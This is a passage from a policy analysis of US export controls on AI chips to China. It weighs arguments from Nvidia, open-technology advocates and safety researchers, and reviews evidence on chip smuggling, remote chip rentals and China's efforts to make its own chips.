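MIRI's agreement could not work without China, and export controls single China out, so critics argue that the controls make a safety agreement harder to reach. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, drew this objection from Beijing. The essay proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible, but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic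 competes with Chinese open-source models.

China would have reasons to complain about chip controls whatever it thought of AI safety, so these statements are weak evidence that the controls are the obstacle. The two governments have also managed some cooperation, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House announced in September 2026. But that announcement came after Washington loosened the chip controls in January and before it issued the remote access rule in November. The hotline is therefore little evidence of whether China would accept inspections as intrusive as MIRI's while the United States was tightening its controls.

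Supporters of the controls reply that a lead gives the United States room to slow down. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, puts America's advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American lab could therefore move some compute to safety and still keep up. If this is right, Estevez's controls give American companies room to be cautious, though he never asked them to be. The argument fails if China gets the chips anyway, and a lead results in caution only if American companies choose to be cautious or the government makes them.

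Lifland doubts that the lead is long enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, and that America is nowhere near that far ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Parrack's figure does not contradict this estimate, because it measures computing capacity rather than how soon China could build equally good models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American labs would slow China somewhat too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Despite his doubts about the lead, Lifland would have the United States pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless,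 he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

Estevez told The Wire China that governments trade away security measures in arms control, though he was talking about a trade deal. By that reasoning, Washington could offer to ease the chip controls if China accepted inspections and limits on AI training, but it would have to make that trade before China can produce equally good chips itself.

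Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI. That would be a large concession for Estevez, who supported the controls in order to keep that lead as large as possible, and he has not said he would accept it. A president could also trade the controls for something unrelated to AI safety, such as a deal on rare earths or tariffs, and would then have less to offer in a later negotiation about AI.

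## The case for open chip markets and open models, and the evidence on the controls

Two groups criticise the chip controls for different reasons. Advocates of open markets, led by Nvidia, want American companies to sell chips to China and almost everyone else because they think the sales keep the United States ahead. Advocates of open technology think powerful AI will spread whatever governments do, and that societies should prepare for it. Estevez has answered Nvidia's side at some length but has said very little about open models.

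### Selling chips to China

Nvidia's side argues that a ban defeats its own purpose. Chinese sales help pay for research on the next American chip. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia chips write programs for Nvidia's software, so switching is expensive. A ban sends those customers to Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips and eventually sell them to other countries along with Chinese models. On this view, the United States is safer if China depends on the "American stack" of chips, software, cloud services and models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has likewise argued for getting as much of the world as possible to build on American technology.

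China accounted for 17% of Nvidia's revenue when BIS issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In its statement against the rule, Nvidia said that "America wins through innovation, competition and by sharing our technologies with the world". It also complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming PCs. In April 2026 Jensen Huang told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

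Estevez replies that Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere. That is a good answer as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes. If demand in other countries fell, the lost Chinese sales could start to cut into Nvidia's research, which Estevez would count as a security problem.

Estevez calls the argument about dependence "specious". China published its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, seven years before the chip controls, and he thinks the plan follows a familiar pattern in which China learns a technology, undercuts the market and then owns it. On that view, American sales would delay China's move to its own chips but not prevent it. He also told The Wire China that if a Chinese model runs on American chips, "it's a Chinese stack at that point".

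That last reply is only partly convincing. A country that uses a Chinese model may come under Chinese influence whatever chips the model runs on, but Washington could still cut off the chips. However, the more willing Washington is to use this leverage, the more reason Beijing has to build its own chips.

### Open models and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made an influential case for open technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They favor resilience instead, which means limiting the damage people can do even with a capable model. For example, finding and fixing software flaws faster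 helps against any attacker.

Some supporters of this approach do not object strongly to chip controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls them "a modest intervention" and accepts that reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. It argues that they do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If controls can delay that spread by only a few months, it says, governments should urgently invest in resilience. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise compares the task to cybersecurity and fraud prevention.

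This argument is strong when applied to terrorists and criminals, who may need only one capable model. It is weaker against Estevez's main concern, because an army that downloads a model still needs chips to adapt it and run many copies. A chip shortage can therefore limit what the army does, even if its model is as good as America's. Resilience also offers little protection against an enemy with better targeting, though it protects much better against the cyberattacks and biological weapons he worries about.

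Estevez spoke only briefly about open models at CSIS in January 2025. He said "have at it" of an adversary that wanted to do nuclear modelling on an open-source model, then added that the United States would probably want to look at that. He also said companies had their own reasons to protect their model weights, unless they ran an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. He did not say whether governments should restrict such models.

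### Whether the controls slowed China

DeepSeek is a poor test of whether a chip ban works, because it trained its well-known model on H800s it could buy legally. But its success shows that Chinese engineers could do a great deal with chips that American officials had failed to restrict. Gregory Allen, interviewing Estevez at CSIS, said DeepSeek's chief executive had named the export controls as his company's biggest challenge, ahead of money and staff.

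Allen also said that someone in touch with Huawei's supply chain had told him that SMIC, Huawei's preferred chipmaker, was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, and that only 20% of the chips from that line worked in November 2024. By this account, the bottleneck was equipment under American export controls. Estevez agreed with Allen that the controls were working. The account was second-hand, but the estimate Feith cited for 2026, which put Huawei's output at 1–2% of America's, also suggests a severe shortage. A Reuters story from November, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), says that Chinese chips still cannot match some capabilities of the H200, which Nvidia announced in 2023.

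The gap between models is much smaller. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, although the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. Estevez says he never expected a huge gap and wanted to keep it as wide as possible. In June 2026 he played down DeepSeek's work with Huawei chips as mostly running models, not training them. But the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Chinese companies can evidently train a good model without Nvidia chips, though it may cost them more.

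Rented chips help explain how China stayed so close. After the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for more chips to rent in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Then Washington announced the remote access rule, and that week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia (The Information, *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

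The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely. This is the most direct evidence of how much delay a control might cause, but it is a forecast, and Moonshot could benefit if Washington believed the rule would do serious harm.

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. American controls were not the only cause, because Beijing was also holding back imports of the H200. The controls have probably slowed China by making computing power scarce and expensive, but no one has shown by how much. As long as Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad, the controls did not fully test the effects of a shortage.

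### Whether they sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

China was spending heavily on chips long before the 2022 controls. Its main state investment fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The increase after the controls was larger, at 69% compared with 47% before them, but the fund was already growing fast. The earlier increase also came under American pressure, since Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The figures leave out private investment and local subsidies.

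Estevez told CSIS that the controls had "probably" made Chinese leaders feel lucky to have started building their own chip industry early. But he said he had read intelligence indicating that China was already pursuing this, and he denied that anything his bureau did was speeding it up. He also said he would rather China spent its money on a chip industry than on missiles.

He is persuasive about the Chinese government's plans but less so about Chinese companies. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company could choose Nvidia regardless of what Beijing wanted. The ban made such companies Huawei customers, and orders from demanding customers help a chipmaker improve. This effect could be large even if Beijing's plans never changed.

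Trump's H200 offer gave some indication of what China would do if it could buy good American chips again. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The officials wanted them to give Chinese chips priority for running models.

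Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). But by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

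Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 that quarter, the revenue would be only $4,000 per chip, far below what an H200 costs. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that most of the chips arrived much earlier. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those sales or the stockpile is smaller than the sources said.

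Beijing's reluctance supports Estevez's view that selling chips would not end China's push for its own. It also weakens Nvidia's claim that Washington kept it out of the Chinese market. But the offer came after more than three years of controls, and Chinese officials had good reason to expect that Washington might cut off the supply again. They might have been less wary in 2021. Chinese companies still want Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no licence, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

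### Whether officials can enforce them

Estevez's description of smuggling as a "little drip" looks doubtful. CNAS's estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 was already large. The research firm SemiAnalysis now says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

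The allegations of autumn 2026 centre on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. It has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, with the hardware worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026)). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The department has also subpoenaed Nvidia. A source told Fox Business that Nvidia is not the target (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt's *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (2026)). Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists want the department to also examine whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling (*DOJ urged to investigate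 Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026)).

Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed documents listing about $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. This total includes deposits and overlapping deals, so it does not measure completed sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*). One customer was Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, which was due to pay refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion under a deal to use computing power abroad. Reuters found no evidence in the documents that the hardware reached China, and could not tell who used it. Washington put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List on 23 November. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips illegally.

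Alibaba could legally rent computing power from Megaspeed until the new rule took effect on 19 November. If that is all it did, the case is a better example of the remote access problem Estevez warned about than of smuggling. But if Megaspeed sent chips to China, Estevez underestimated what a single company could do.

A chipmaker that cuts off a suspicious customer may not stop that customer from getting its chips. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Other companies build and sell servers containing Nvidia chips, so investigators have to check those sellers too.

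Some restricted chips seem to be in use in China. Documents obtained by Bloomberg describe a deal by Moonshot to rent 32 servers there with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that remains banned, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, enough to be useful for research but far too few to compete with the largest American training clusters. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that Chinese universities under American restrictions had bought Nvidia chips.

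Smuggled chips may be "enough" to train a competitive model or supply a military laboratory, but probably not for China to match American computing power. Estevez was thinking of the volume China needs overall, and the rise in black-market prices suggests that smugglers are not meeting demand.

Rented chips may be easier to control, because a large cloud company has contracts, customers and a business to lose. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that even before the rule, Nvidia had begun requiring partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences or cut off access, so it is too early to know how many Chinese users will regain access through intermediaries.

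### Superintelligence and the case for strict controls

A Brookings article published in February 2026 gives a different reason to loosen the controls. It argues that a strict ban makes sense if superintelligence is close and requires the best chips, because delaying China by a few years might then give the United States a permanent advantage. Otherwise, a ban shuts American companies out of the world's largest chip market and lets Chinese chips take their place. The article judged that AI progress had plateaued and that Trump was therefore probably right to loosen the controls.

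That judgement is now out of date. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete successfully half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour of skilled human work in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, measured on newer and harder tasks. By Brookings's reasoning, this rapid progress strengthens the case for strict controls, though it does not prove that superintelligence is near.

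Estevez's case would hold even if AI progress plateaued, because existing AI can already help an army. But a long plateau would weaken it somewhat. If every country had equally good models and needed few chips to run them, access to the best chips would matter less.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. A report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record's account of the report, companies choose the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

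An American company can run a Chinese model on American chips, which is awkward for Nvidia's side because it means that selling the chips does not ensure that customers will choose the rest of the American stack. Estevez made this point about China, and it now applies in the United States.

It is also awkward for supporters of the controls, because four years of restrictions did not stop Chinese developers from making models that American companies want, and a chip ban cannot stop anyone from downloading them. The controls could still limit how often Chinese companies release better models, as Moonshot's reported forecast suggests.

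Advocates of open technology can point to the low prices and wider choice that these models bring. They also have to address a security risk that openness itself creates, since a company may build its products on a model whose developer answers to Beijing. The chairmen accept part of the advocates' argument by calling for American open models, which would give companies an alternative they could also download and adapt.
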